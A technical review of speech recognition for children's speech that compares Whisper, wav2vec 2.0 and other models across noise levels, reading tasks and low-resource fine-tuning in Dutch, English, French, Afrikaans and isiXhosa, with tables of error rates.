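Chatter at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB raised this model's error rate by only two points, but the error rate nearly doubled when the ratio fell from 0 to −5 dB. In the tablet example, the ratio falls past 0 dB when the child is somewhere between one and two metres from the microphone. A model not trained on chatter would probably do worse at every level.

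Noise reduction helped little at 0 dB because the software distorts the speech as it removes the noise. Mixing the cleaned audio with the original worked better.

A model that does best in quiet conditions may not do best in babble. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared Google's Gemini with a system that transcribes speech with Whisper and passes the text to a language model. The task was to judge whether spoken film reviews were positive. Gemini was two points more accurate than the Whisper system in quiet conditions, but 5.6 points less accurate when the babble was as loud as the speech (0 dB).

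### Quiet and noisy recordings of Dutch children

Lathouwers and colleagues tested nine models on two collections of Dutch children's speech. JASMIN contains recordings of children aged 7 to 11 with little noise, and the test used 1,550 recordings of them reading aloud. DART comes from a reading tutor, and its recordings have more background noise and vary in microphone quality.

For the error rates, the researchers used only 1,047 of DART's 2,343 recordings. They left out those with marked noise or hesitations, and those where two annotators disagreed about whether the child had read correctly. They fine-tuned five of the models on about eight hours of JASMIN. UER is the utterance error rate:

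| Model | JASMIN WER | JASMIN CER | JASMIN UER | DART WER | DART CER | DART UER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large, unadapted | 16.9% | 9.3% | 58.0% | 77.6% | 46.0% | 76.4% |
| Whisper large, with a prompt | 15.7% | 7.1% | 56.6% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 73.5% |
| Whisper small, fine-tuned | 8.9% | 3.3% | 37.7% | 75.6% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| Whisper medium, fine-tuned | 5.54% | 2.1% | 27.1% | 70.37% | 33.3% | 63.1% |
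| Whisper large, fine-tuned | 5.46% | 2.0% | 27.1% | 78.4% | 38.3% | 67.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, unadapted | 23.6% | 8.4% | 75.5% | 111.1% | 60.8% | 94.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, fine-tuned | 12.2% | 3.7% | 47.9% | 98.7% | 46.0% | 86.5% |
| Parakeet, unadapted | 17.9% | 9.0% | 61.6% | 99.9% | 55.1% | 93.0% |
| Parakeet, fine-tuned | 6.2% | 2.4% | 29.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% | 70.8% |

The prompt in the second row was a set of phrases typical of Dutch children, including misspelled words, meant to make Whisper transcribe the speech exactly as spoken.

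Fine-tuning Whisper's large model cut its WER on JASMIN by two thirds but raised it slightly on DART, from 77.6% to 78.4%. (The paper's text reports a 7.2-point improvement on DART for this model, but that figure belongs to the medium model.) Lathouwers and colleagues suggest that eight hours of speech may suit a medium-sized model better than a large one.

The gap between a WER of 5.54% on JASMIN and 70.37% on DART may reflect the length of the recordings as well as noise. About 90% of JASMIN's recordings are sentences, while 91.5% of the DART recordings in this test are single words. A common error on DART was to split a word in two, such as "de haal" for "verhaal" (story), which gives a one-word recording a WER of 200%. Insertions made up 30.5% of the errors on DART, or about 21 of the 70 percentage points. The UER counts a recording only once, however many errors it has, and by that measure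 the gap is smaller but still large, at 27% on JASMIN against 63% on DART.

The readers differ too. DART's are beginners, who often break words up or spell them out. Lathouwers and colleagues call them third graders, although the title of an earlier paper on the same tutor says first graders. Both may be right, because Dutch children usually start learning to read in the third year of primary school, at about six. But reading mistakes probably explain less of the gap than one might expect, because only 20% of the DART recordings in this test contain one, compared with 54% in JASMIN.

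The fine-tuned models also had an advantage on JASMIN because they had trained on other recordings from the same collection. The researchers split it by recording and not by child, so the models may have heard some of the test children in training. This helps explain their strong results on JASMIN, but Whisper without fine-tuning had no such training and its gap was still 61 points.

Noise caused some of the errors. The fine-tuned medium model sometimes added "ja" (yes) when children were yelling in the background. But it also confused long and short vowels and repeatedly wrote "bestproe" for a normally pronounced "besproei" (spray). To find out how much noise matters, researchers would need to record the same children reading the same words in quiet and noisy rooms.

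### Accepting only transcripts that match the prompt

In a reading exercise, the text that the child should read is known in advance. Lathouwers and colleagues used this to pick out recordings that need no human check. They accepted a recording as correctly read only if the transcript was identical to the prompt. Precision is the share of accepted recordings that the child really had read correctly, and recall is the share of correct readings that the method accepted. These are the results for the fine-tuned medium model, this time on all of DART:

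| | Recordings | Read correctly | Accepted | Accepted and correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASMIN | 1,550 | 720 | 651 | 640 | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| DART | 2,343 | 1,280 | 424 | 421 | 99.3% | 32.9% |

A model with a WER of 70% can have such high precision because its errors rarely happen to match the prompt exactly. The bigger danger is a decoder that replaces a child's misreading with the correct word. With unadapted Whisper, precision on JASMIN was only 80%, so the child had misread one in five of the accepted recordings. Even the fine-tuned model turned one child's "brieft" into "brief" (Dutch for "letter").

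The counts imply that the researchers counted a DART reading as wrong only if both annotators marked it wrong, which may overstate the precision. But on the smaller set without disputed recordings, precision was 100% and recall was 36.6%.

For someone transcribing a large collection, the method removes 18% of the work on DART and 42% on JASMIN. It's much less useful for marking a test. A child who read 30 words correctly would get credit for about ten, and a child in a noisy corner would probably get fewer. Recall on DART rose to 44.4%, with a precision of 97.9%, when a recording was accepted if the output of any of three fine-tuned models matched the prompt.

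### Continued pretraining on classroom recordings

Accurate transcripts of lessons cost three to five dollars per minute of audio, by Attia's estimate, but recordings without transcripts are easier to find. Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2024), in *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0*, used them for continued pretraining, which means giving an already pretrained encoder more of the same self-supervised training on new audio. They proceeded as follows:

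1. They started from a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on English audiobooks, telephone calls and other noisy speech.
2. They continued its pretraining on 5,235 hours of recordings from American fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons. Each lesson had two or three recordings from different microphones, so the hours count the same lesson more than once.
3. They fine-tuned the model on accurate transcripts of five lessons and tested it on a sixth, repeating this so that each of the six served once as the test.
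4. They added a language model built from the text of 1,660 lessons.

They then repeated the fine-tuning and testing on six lessons from three other schools. The table gives the averages and some of the individual lessons, with a fine-tuned small Whisper model for comparison:

| Lessons | wav2vec 2.0, no continued pretraining | wav2vec 2.0, continued pretraining | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|
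| Maths collection, average of six | 28.0% | 17.7% | 19.1% |
| – close microphone, best result | 19.1% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| – close microphone, much pupil chatter | 28.1% | 17.6% | 27.0% |
| – distant microphone | 54.0% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Other schools, average of six | 31.5% | 26.5% | 28.5% |
| – noisiest lesson | 49.0% | 41.5% | 55.8% |

The largest gain came in the lesson recorded with a distant microphone, where the error rate halved. The model's fine-tuning data had no transcripts of distant-microphone recordings, but its continued pretraining data included such recordings.

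In the lesson with the most chatter, Whisper mixed background words into the teacher's sentences and at one point wrote "the" 206 times in a row. Whisper had a lower error rate than the adapted model in six of the 12 lessons, so the adapted model's better average comes largely from the noisiest lessons.

The ten-point gain on the maths lessons may be inflated. The 5,235 hours are the total for the whole collection, so they appear to include the audio of the test lessons, though not the transcripts. The gain was five points on the lessons from other schools, which don't have this problem.

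A model pretrained from scratch on only the same 5,235 hours of classroom recordings had WERs of 30.3% and 38.6% on the two sets, higher than the model with no classroom pretraining.

In the dissertation, Attia added a step between continued pretraining and fine-tuning that trained the model on rough transcripts of the maths lessons. Other researchers had made these transcripts to study teaching, leaving out names and some passages, and the timings could be wrong by tens of seconds. After this step, the model got 32.3% of words wrong on a new set of test lessons. Fine-tuning it on another ten hours of accurate transcripts reduced this to 13.5%, compared with 16.5% for a model that had only the accurate ones. In the other schools, the two fine-tuned models got 23.7% and 27.9% of words wrong, respectively.

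Attia also tried Qwen-Omni2.5, a general-purpose model that accepts audio and is more than 20 times as large. Even with a lesson plan and the pupils' names as hints, its WER was 33.2% unadapted and 22.5% after fine-tuning. The hints gave the model some help because Attia had produced them from transcripts of the same lessons. But Attia fine-tuned only the language component, not the audio encoder, so the model might do much better with full training.

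### Errors that remained

In the noisiest lesson, the model with continued pretraining still got more than 40% of words wrong. Attia considers even the best average error rates, 13.5% and 23.7%, too high for many classroom uses.

These averages are also a poor measure of how well the model recognises children, because teachers did between 68% and 92% of the talking in the six maths lessons. In the lesson with the most chatter, the teacher spoke for 84% of the time and the overall WER was 17.6%. If the model got 10% of the teacher's words wrong, it must have got about 58% of the pupils' words wrong. If it got 15% of the teacher's wrong, the figure for pupils would be about 31%. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026) notes that earlier classroom studies don't compare recognition of teachers and pupils within the same lessons. The model also doesn't identify who is speaking, which matters if several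 children share a device.

Differences between teachers also remained. In four further maths lessons, the adapted model's WER was 13.0% for a white teacher and between 15.5% and 18.6% for three Asian and African American teachers. An earlier version of the study, *Continued Pretraining for Domain Adaptation of Wav2vec2.0 in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), attributes a similar pattern to bias, because the white teacher's error rate was lower even though he had the largest class and a microphone that clicked against his shirt buttons. Four lessons are too few to confirm this. The earlier version also lists a distant microphone for the lesson with the highest error rate, whereas the dissertation lists a close one.

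All these lessons were in English, with pupils in fourth to eighth grade. Few low-resource languages have thousands of hours of classroom recordings, but smaller amounts of audio may help. Attia and colleagues cite a study in which continued pretraining on 70 hours of Punjabi reduced WER from 30.8% to 22.2%. However, that study adapted a model to a new language rather than to noisy classrooms.

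## Why are single letters and words harder than sentences?

A single word gives a recogniser less context than a sentence does. The recogniser is also more likely to replace an unfamiliar word, or a child's misreading, with a familiar word. In a study of French children aged five to eight, the best model got 16% of speech sounds wrong in sentences, 26% in single words and 33% in lists of made-up words. These are phoneme error rates, so the pattern isn't just due to the way one-word answers distort word error rate.

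The difference matters for reading tests. In the Early Grade Reading Assessment (EGRA), a one-to-one oral test used widely in low- and middle-income countries, children read aloud letters and single words as well as short texts.

### Half a second in a 30-second window

A child who reads "cat" aloud speaks for about half a second, or 25 frames of 20 milliseconds each. Whisper's encoder takes in 30 seconds at a time, or 1,500 frames, so the word fills less than 2% of the window. OpenAI's standard code fills the rest with silence, which is called padding.

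Whisper pads short recordings to 30 seconds because of how it was trained. *Moonshine* (2024), a paper on recognisers for live captions and voice commands, explains that the architecture could process shorter inputs, but OpenAI seems to have trained Whisper only on examples exactly 30 seconds long. Without padding, a shorter input would therefore be unlike anything in its training data.

In *NPUsper*, which presents a system for live transcription on phones, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper's base model on 250 clips of English audiobooks with and without padding. The output contained invented text on 34.4% of the clips without padding and on none with it. Larger models weren't reliably better without padding, with rates of 24.0% for the small model and 36.4% for the medium one. The clips were probably whole sentences, since those in a related test by the same team lasted about nine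 seconds. A half-second clip is even further from what Whisper was trained on.

Without padding, most of the extra errors came from text the model invented after the real words. Deleting that text from the end of each transcript brought the error rates close to those with padding, so the model had recognised the speech but kept producing text after it ended.

One method detects invented text as the decoder writes it, by tracking which frames of the audio the decoder draws on most heavily for each new word. These frames normally move forward in time from one word to the next, but with invented words they often jump back. Stopping at the first backward jump cut the rate of invented text to zero for the base model, 2.0% for the small one and 6.8% for the medium one. The method compares each word with the one before it, so it could remove invented text after a child's one-word answer but couldn't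 check whether the first word was right.

*WhisperFlow* (2024) replaces most of the padding with a "hush word", a half-second sound that the researchers trained to make Whisper stop. Longer hush words caused new hallucinations, especially when the speech was short.

Padding stops the model from generating extra text, but it adds no information about the word. In a sentence, the encoder can compare an unclear vowel with the speaker's other vowels, but 1,475 frames of silence contain no vowels to compare it with. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on short phrases spoken by synthetic voices in 83 languages. The model recovered 69.8% of the phrases, and 68.5% when Zolkepli added two seconds of recorded room noise on each side. Surrounding speech does seem to help, as Lavechin and colleagues found when they gave BabAR 20 seconds of audio around each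 vocalisation.

The 69.8% probably makes Whisper look better than it would on children's single words. The phrases had a median length of two words and were ones that Whisper tends to hallucinate, such as "thank you for watching", so its decoder is already likely to produce them. Zolkepli also discarded synthetic clips that a recogniser couldn't transcribe. But the test was harder in other ways, because it covered languages that Whisper handles badly and the model had to identify the language.

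### No neighbouring words

A decoder weighs how well a word fits the sound against how likely the word is in that place. For a word w, audio x and the surrounding words c, the trade-off is roughly

$$p(w \mid x, c) \propto p(x \mid w) \times p(w \mid c)$$

Whisper doesn't calculate the two parts separately, but the effect is similar. Suppose a child says "bun" and the recording fits "bun" twice as well as "done". These are the odds, with invented word frequencies:

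| | Fit to the sound, bun : done | Likelihood in that place, bun : done | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word on its own | 2 : 1 | 1 : 20 | 10 to 1 for "done" |
| After "I ate a" | 2 : 1 | 100 : 1 | 200 to 1 for "bun" |

The recording is equally clear in both cases. On its own, the word loses to a commoner one that sounds similar.

Letters are especially hard to recognise because many of their names differ by a single consonant. The English names of b, c, d, e, g, p, t and v all end in the same vowel. The main difference between "b" and "p" is how soon the vocal folds start to vibrate after the lips open, and that difference is only about 40 milliseconds, or two frames. The surrounding words help a recogniser tell "big" from "pig", since the two rarely fit the same sentence, but a letter spoken alone has no such context.

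### Sounds and words missing from the training text

In many reading tests, children have to give the sound of a letter instead of its name. A child who sees "m" should say "mmm", and one who sees "b" might say "buh". These sounds have no agreed spelling and rarely appear in subtitles, so few of the transcripts used to train Whisper's decoder contain them. The decoder will usually output the closest-sounding word instead, perhaps "but" for "buh".

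Made-up words such as "dap" or "fim" test whether a child can sound out letters without having memorised the word. They are chosen because they don't appear in ordinary text. A decoder can still spell them out in pieces, but it rates each piece as less likely than it would in a real word.

CTC models have a milder form of the same weakness, because an encoder can pick up common words during training. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) shows this for wav2vec 2.0, using the fact that people who say "green boat" quickly often pronounce it "greem boat". The model relied strongly on learned word patterns to undo such changes when the altered form, like "greem", wasn't a word. When the altered form was a real word, the sound took priority, even if the original word fit the sentence better. If a child reads "greem" from a list of made-up words, the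 model could therefore transcribe it as "green".

One way to help a model recognise rare words is to give it a list of them. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, found that versions of Whisper that accept such a list made up to 88% fewer errors on the listed words, with little effect on other words. But a reading test has to detect when a child sees "dap" and says "dab". If the list contains "dap", the model becomes more likely to write "dap" whichever of the two the child says.

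Another option is to recognise speech sounds instead of words. *KIRA* (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026), an English reading screener for the first years of school, uses a word recogniser only for passages. For single words, it compares the output of a phoneme recogniser with the expected sounds. Fine-tuning on MyST lowered the recogniser's phoneme error rate from 41.7% to 23.0%, but the test used MyST recordings that mostly last 10 to 15 seconds, not single words. The researchers also generated the phoneme transcripts automatically from the written words. The model therefore learned how words should sound rather than how each child said them, and could overlook the mistakes it needs to find.

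### Guessing the language from one word

"No" is a word in English, Spanish and Italian, so the word alone doesn't identify the language. Misidentifying the language affects everything Whisper transcribes. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) reports that when researchers altered the encoder's output to indicate a different language, Whisper transcribed in that language.

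Fernandes and Choudhary (2026), in *Anuvani-LID*, measured how quickly language identification breaks down in short clips. They tested Indian languages and used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each language and then averages over the languages. A perfect system scores 1, and random guessing among ten languages scores about 0.1. These are results on read sentences from FLEURS, cut to length:

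| System | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Anuvani-LID, built for the task | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.23 |

GPT-audio, OpenAI's general-purpose audio model, scored only 0.14 at one second. Gemini had an easier task than Anuvani-LID because it chose among ten languages instead of 23.

Fernandes and Choudhary explain that the features that separate related languages, such as tone or vowel length, occur only now and then, so a one-second clip may contain none of them. Training is also part of the problem, since cutting some of the training clips short raised their model's score by 6.4 points out of 100 on one-second clips and 9.5 points on half-second clips. But even their finished model scored only 55 out of 100 on half-second clips, which are about as long as a child's one-word answer.

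Accents also make it harder for a recogniser to identify the language. In *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), Whisper's small model identified English correctly in 98.5% of recordings of American speakers, 75.2% of recordings of Singaporeans and 61.4% of recordings of Malaysians. It may also misidentify the language when a child is learning to read in a second language. *Beyond WER* (2025) left out languages for which Whisper's WER was above 60% because the model often misidentified them.

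A school can avoid most of these errors by setting the language manually, but Whisper has codes for only 15 of the 23 languages in the Indian study. It has no code for isiXhosa, the language Chevtchenko and colleagues used in their letter and word test.

### A familiar word in place of what the child said

Recognisers learn to leave out false starts and repetitions because ordinary transcripts omit them. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (Dietz Smith, Yee and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about reading tests, where teachers also want to know about the false starts. The researchers, all at Apple, had more than 124,000 recordings of 367 children aged five to nine reading sentences, with verbatim transcripts.

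They tried giving Whisper the text that the child was supposed to read. The table shows the results for the medium model, including the share of substituted words (such as "quiet" for "quick") that it caught:

| | WER | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 9.7% | 89% |
| Unadapted, given the text | 7.9% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned | 8.9% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned, given the text | 4.0% | 51% |
| The text itself, ignoring the audio | 6.5% | 0% |

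The last row shows a risk of using WER to choose a model for reading tests. These children read most words correctly, so a program that always output the text they were asked to read, whatever they said, would have a lower WER than unadapted Whisper but detect none of their mistakes.

Giving Whisper the text lowered its WER but made it miss about half of the substitutions. The 89% for unadapted Whisper is less impressive than it looks, because most of the words it flagged were its own errors rather than the child's. Dietz Smith and colleagues also trained a version that marks mistakes as it transcribes, and its most common error was marking a substituted word as correct.

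A prompt can also have the opposite effect. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) prompted Whisper with text full of deliberate mistakes, which encouraged it to write down what it heard and helped it catch more reading mistakes, especially inserted words. But when the prompt was a garbled version of the passage itself, Whisper got better at finding substitutions and much worse at finding skipped words.

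All these children were reading sentences. With a single word, the decoder has no surrounding words to use as context, so if it is prompted with the target word, that word is its only context. The prompt could then bias it more strongly towards marking the answer correct than it does with sentences, although neither study tested this.

### Text from silence

A child who doesn't know a word may say nothing. The right transcript is then empty, but Whisper often writes something anyway.

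In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3, with the language set to English, on 301,317 clips without speech, including animal noises, machines, white noise and silence. It output words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth. Such phrases probably come from the video subtitles in Whisper's training data.

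The researchers then took 200 of the sounds and cut or joined them to different lengths:

| Length | Clips with invented text | Invented texts that were among the 30 commonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

Whisper was over four times as likely to produce text from one-second clips as from ten-second ones. It often wrote different text for the same sound at different lengths, so the type of noise doesn't determine what it writes. The 200 sounds were unusually likely to cause hallucinations at their original length (70.5% did), so the comparison between lengths is more useful than the rates themselves.

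Deleting stock phrases afterwards is only a partial solution. Barański and colleagues made a list of phrases to delete but left out common ones such as "so", "the" and "thank you", because people really say them. This is a problem for reading tests because "the", "so" and "you" were among the six most common inventions and are also among the first words children learn to read. If a child stays silent at "the" and Whisper outputs "the", the program marks the word as read correctly.

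Whisper can also replace real speech with a stock phrase. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognisers for dictation in October and November 2026. On two short clips from Spain, out of 20, the copy of Whisper large-v3 that they ran themselves wrote a phrase such as "Muchas gracias" in place of everything the speaker had said. OpenAI's hosted version produced text for all ten of their clips that contained no speech, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching."

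Newer recognisers still produce text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so on 25.2% of a set of noise recordings, and FunASR on 29.3%.

Training a model to stay silent can make it ignore quiet or brief speech. Zolkepli compared Whisper large-v3 with a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included many recordings without speech:

| Model | Wrote words on silence | Recovered short phrases |
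|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| large-v3 after Zolkepli's fine-tuning | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The Malay version also produced no text for 58% of clips in which a sound or word was repeated, so it may also fail on children who say "b-b-ball". Zolkepli's remedy was to fine-tune on recordings without speech and on recordings in which a voice really says the stock phrases. This improved both scores, but the average CER over 58 languages worsened from 30.5% to 39.8%. The short phrases in the test came from the same kind of synthetic voice as those in training, so the gain might be smaller with real children.

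*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) shows that hallucination can also be reduced without retraining the model, by moving the encoder's output away from patterns typical of hallucination. This cut the share of non-speech clips on which large-v3 wrote text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small rise in WER on speech.

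### What removing silence first can cost

A more common approach is to remove silence before the recogniser runs. A small model called a voice activity detector decides whether each moment contains speech and cuts out those that don't. To test this, Barański and colleagues took recordings that Whisper had transcribed perfectly and added other sounds before or after the speech, which raised the WER to 104.8%. A detector called Silero reduced it to 8.0%, and deleting stock phrases as well reduced it to 6.5%.

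Those recordings contained normal speaking voices. Mansoor and colleagues found a very different result for whispers. They ran Whisper large-v3 on all of the audio, and then on what was left after Silero or another detector, TEN, had removed the silence:

| | All audio | Silero | TEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, normal voice, one speaker | 8.3% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| WER, whispering, one speaker | 10.1% | 51.4% | 10.7% |
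| WER, whispering, 107 speakers | 11.5% | 38.3% | 14.4% |
| Clips without speech that produced text | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Silero stopped all the invented text but discarded much of the whispering, classing only 37% of it as speech, compared with 79% for TEN. Making Silero less strict still left a word error rate of 41.1% for the one speaker. TEN kept more of the whispering but was more likely to treat background talk as speech, which would be a drawback in a classroom.

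The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser, though they have released their code and transcripts. All the speakers in the whispering tests were adults.

Children who are unsure of a word often mumble or whisper it. Some letter sounds, such as "sss", "fff" and "t" on its own, resemble whispers because the vocal folds don't vibrate. A detector that discards whispers might discard these sounds too, and the program would then mark a correct answer as silence. Nobody appears to have tested this, so a school using such a detector should first check it on recordings of children saying letter sounds.

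### The French reading tutor

*Self-Supervised Models for Phoneme Recognition*, by Block Medin, Pellegrini and Gelin, has the best comparison of reading tasks. Its recordings come from a French reading tutor and were made mostly in classrooms. In them, children aged five to eight read sentences, single words, lists of words and lists of made-up words. The models transcribe speech sounds instead of words so that a program can detect a misreading that isn't a real word.

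The initial training set was 13 hours of recordings, containing only sentences and single words, all read correctly. The three-hour test set included all four tasks, and the children had misread about a quarter of its words. People transcribed the misread words sound by sound, so a model got full credit if it accurately wrote down a misreading.

The researchers compared two models:

- WavLM base+, a relative of HuBERT with 95 million parameters, pretrained on about 94,000 hours of English. Its pretraining included simulated noise and overlapping voices.
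- A supervised model with 14 million parameters, trained on 150 hours of French adults reading aloud. It has both a CTC output and a decoder.

They then adapted both to the 13 hours of child speech. Training only a new output layer for WavLM gave a PER of 39.2%, while training the Transformer as well reduced it to 26.1%. With only the output layer trained, HuBERT had a PER of 46.3% and wav2vec 2.0 had one of 62.9%. Fine-tuning WavLM on 161 hours of MyST before the French recordings raised its PER to 36.3%, perhaps because MyST is in English and its speakers are older and not reading aloud.

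The results by task show where the two adapted models differ:

| Task | In the training data? | PER, WavLM | PER, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Yes | 16.4% | 16.5% |
| Single words | Yes | 25.5% | 34.0% |
| Word lists | No | 28.3% | 46.5% |
| Made-up word lists | No | 32.9% | 59.0% |
| All tasks | | 26.1% | 40.5% |

The small model did as well as WavLM, which is almost seven times its size, on sentences but was 26 points worse on made-up words. Block Medin and colleagues attribute the gap to WavLM's pretraining, which used far more speech and didn't tie the model to particular words. The smaller model's decoder may also have contributed, because it had learned which French sounds usually follow one another, while WavLM had no decoder. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

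Noise made a large difference too:

| Background noise | WavLM, all tasks | Smaller model, all tasks | WavLM, sentences | Smaller model, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (SNR above 25 dB) | 13.4% | 14.6% | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| Medium (10 to 25 dB) | 21.7% | 24.6% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| High (below 10 dB) | 31.6% | 40.6% | 26.8% | 30.0% |

The smaller model was slightly better than WavLM on quiet sentences and slightly worse on noisy ones. For WavLM, a sentence in high noise was about as hard as the average single word.

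The columns for all tasks don't fit the other results. The smaller model's overall PER was 40.5%, which could match these columns only if nearly every recording were very noisy. But the average SNR was about 20 dB, so the noise breakdown may cover only some of the recordings. The sentence figures don't have this problem.

### Context, unfamiliar material or reading difficulty?

WavLM's PER was 16.5 points higher for made-up words than for sentences. Going through the tasks one at a time helps to narrow down the causes:

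| Change of task | What changes | WavLM | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence to single word | Less audio and no neighbouring words | +9.1 points | +17.5 points |
| Single word to word list | More audio, but a task missing from training | +2.8 points | +12.5 points |
| Word list to made-up word list | Words that neither model nor child knows | +4.6 points | +12.5 points |

More than half of WavLM's increase came between sentences and single words. Both tasks were in the training data, so an unfamiliar format can't explain it. Lack of context is the most likely cause, and the one the researchers suggest. They point out that some of the words have only two speech sounds, which gives the model's attention mechanism little context to use.

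Lack of audio can't fully explain the errors, because both models did worse on lists than on single words, even though lists contain more speech. Several unrelated words in a row may help the model adjust to a child's voice, but they don't help it predict the next word. The lists were also new to the models, which could have cancelled out any benefit from the extra audio.

Reading difficulty is the hardest cause to rule out. The models were trained only on correct readings, so they probably do worse on misread words, and children surely misread more made-up words than words in simple sentences. Suppose a model gets 10% of the sounds wrong in correctly read words and 60% in misread ones. If children misread 13% of the words in sentences and 46% of the made-up words, its PER would be 16.5% for sentences and 33% for made-up words. That would account for WavLM's whole gap without any effect of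 context. The 60% is probably too high, but the study doesn't report misreadings or noise levels for each task, so its averages can't rule out a large effect.

Calculating the PER for each task using only correctly read words would remove most of this uncertainty, and the researchers already have the labels they need. To isolate the effect of context, the same children would need to read the same words alone, in a list and in a sentence.

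## How far does fine-tuning on a little child speech go?

Fine-tuning on a little child speech helps a great deal when it closely matches the speech the recogniser has to transcribe. Five minutes of transcribed stories cut Whisper's WER on Afrikaans preschoolers from 88% to 47%, and about four hours cut it to 18%. For isiXhosa, the same amounts left WER at 80% and 51%. Choosing the right text often helped more than adding hours. In English, WER for three- and four-year-olds was still about 30% after training on hundreds of hours of child speech.

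### Five minutes of preschoolers' stories

Jacobs and colleagues had recordings of 311 South African children aged four and five, from 55 classrooms. Each child looked at a series of pictures, told a story about them in Afrikaans or isiXhosa, and answered questions. Some recordings have chatter or the sound of a vacuum cleaner in them, and the researchers kept most of these because a real system would have to work with similar noise.

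They had about five hours of transcribed speech in each language, but few teams could collect that much. They therefore allowed themselves only five minutes of transcribed child speech per language, from five children, and tried several ways of making up for the rest. These are the WERs of Whisper's medium model on 19 other children in each language:

| Fine-tuning data | Afrikaans | isiXhosa |
|---|---|---|
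| None | 88.1% | 105.6% |
| 5 minutes of child speech | 47.4% | 80.4% |
| The same, with low-rank adaptation | 41.1% | 88.7% |
| 56 hours of adults reading documents, then the 5 minutes | 42.6% | 73.9% |
| The same, with the adults' voices converted | 42.3% | 74.7% |
| 5 minutes of child speech and 30 minutes of an adult reading children's stories | 33.7% | 70.2% |
| The same, plus a copy of the adult in converted voices | 31.6% | 68.1% |
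| 5 minutes of child speech and 1 hour with machine-made transcripts | 39.9% | 74.5% |
| Everything except low-rank adaptation | 29.8% | 62.1% |
| About 4 hours of child speech, all transcribed by people | 18.3% | 50.9% |

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that changes the model less. It leaves each large matrix of weights, W, as it is and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

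$$W' = W + BA$$

*Behind the Scenes* (2025), which used LoRA to make Whisper recognise emotions, describes B as having d rows and r columns, and A as having r rows and d columns. In Whisper's medium model d is 1,024, so a full matrix holds about a million numbers. Jacobs and colleagues set r to 32, so A and B together hold 65,536 numbers, about 6% as many.

LoRA adjusts so few numbers that a model can't easily memorise five minutes of speech, which may explain the six-point gain in Afrikaans. But in isiXhosa, LoRA raised the WER by eight points. Whisper's training data included no isiXhosa, so the model probably needed bigger changes than LoRA allowed. *Adaptive Fisher-Whitened Cross-Covariance for Low-Resource Speech Recognition* (2026) supports this explanation. With less than ten hours of training data per language, full fine-tuning did best among the standard methods in most of the languages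 tested. LoRA came close with r at 128, but with r at 8 its WER was 2 to 8 points higher.

The 56 hours of adult speech came mostly from people reading government documents. A model fine-tuned on this speech alone got about 94% of the children's words wrong in both languages. Fine-tuning on the adult speech before the five minutes of child speech lowered the WER by 4.8 points in Afrikaans and 6.5 in isiXhosa. This gain disappeared with all four hours of child speech.

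In the next experiment, one adult per language read aloud transcripts of stories that other children had told. Half an hour of these recordings gave the largest gain of any single method.

Voice conversion makes a recording sound as if another speaker had said the same words. kNN-VC, the method used here, replaces each frame of the adult's speech with an average of the most similar frames from the target voices. Jacobs and colleagues assumed that a team would have no clean child speech in its own language, so they used the voices of 40 British children reading English as targets. Conversion lowered the WER by about two points when the adult was reading the children's stories, but made almost no difference when the adult was reading the documents.

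The researchers made the machine transcripts by running the model fine-tuned on five minutes of speech on the rest of the children's recordings. They kept the transcripts the model gave the highest probability and trained a new model on these and the original five minutes. This lowered the WER by 5.9 points in isiXhosa, even though the model that produced the transcripts got 80% of words wrong. It got only 34% of characters wrong, which means many of the wrong words were nearly right. Adding a second hour of lower-probability transcripts made the results slightly worse in both languages.

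On a final set of 14 children per language, combining the methods gave a WER of 29.0% in Afrikaans and 57.3% in isiXhosa, compared with 42.8% and 78.7% for five minutes of child speech alone. Transcribing all four hours gave WERs of 17.5% and 51.9%, so the combination closed just over half of the gap between five minutes and four hours in Afrikaans and 80% of it in isiXhosa.

On the 19 children, the combined model lowered the character error rate (CER) from 27.9% to 17.3% in Afrikaans and from 34.0% to 26.1% in isiXhosa. On the final 14 children, its CER was 17.4% in Afrikaans and 22.6% in isiXhosa.

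The method needed more than five minutes of human transcription, though, because somebody had to write down the children's stories before the adult could read them. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that suitable text is still easier to get than child recordings. A team could perhaps ask adults to write simple stories about the same pictures, but nobody has tested how well that works.

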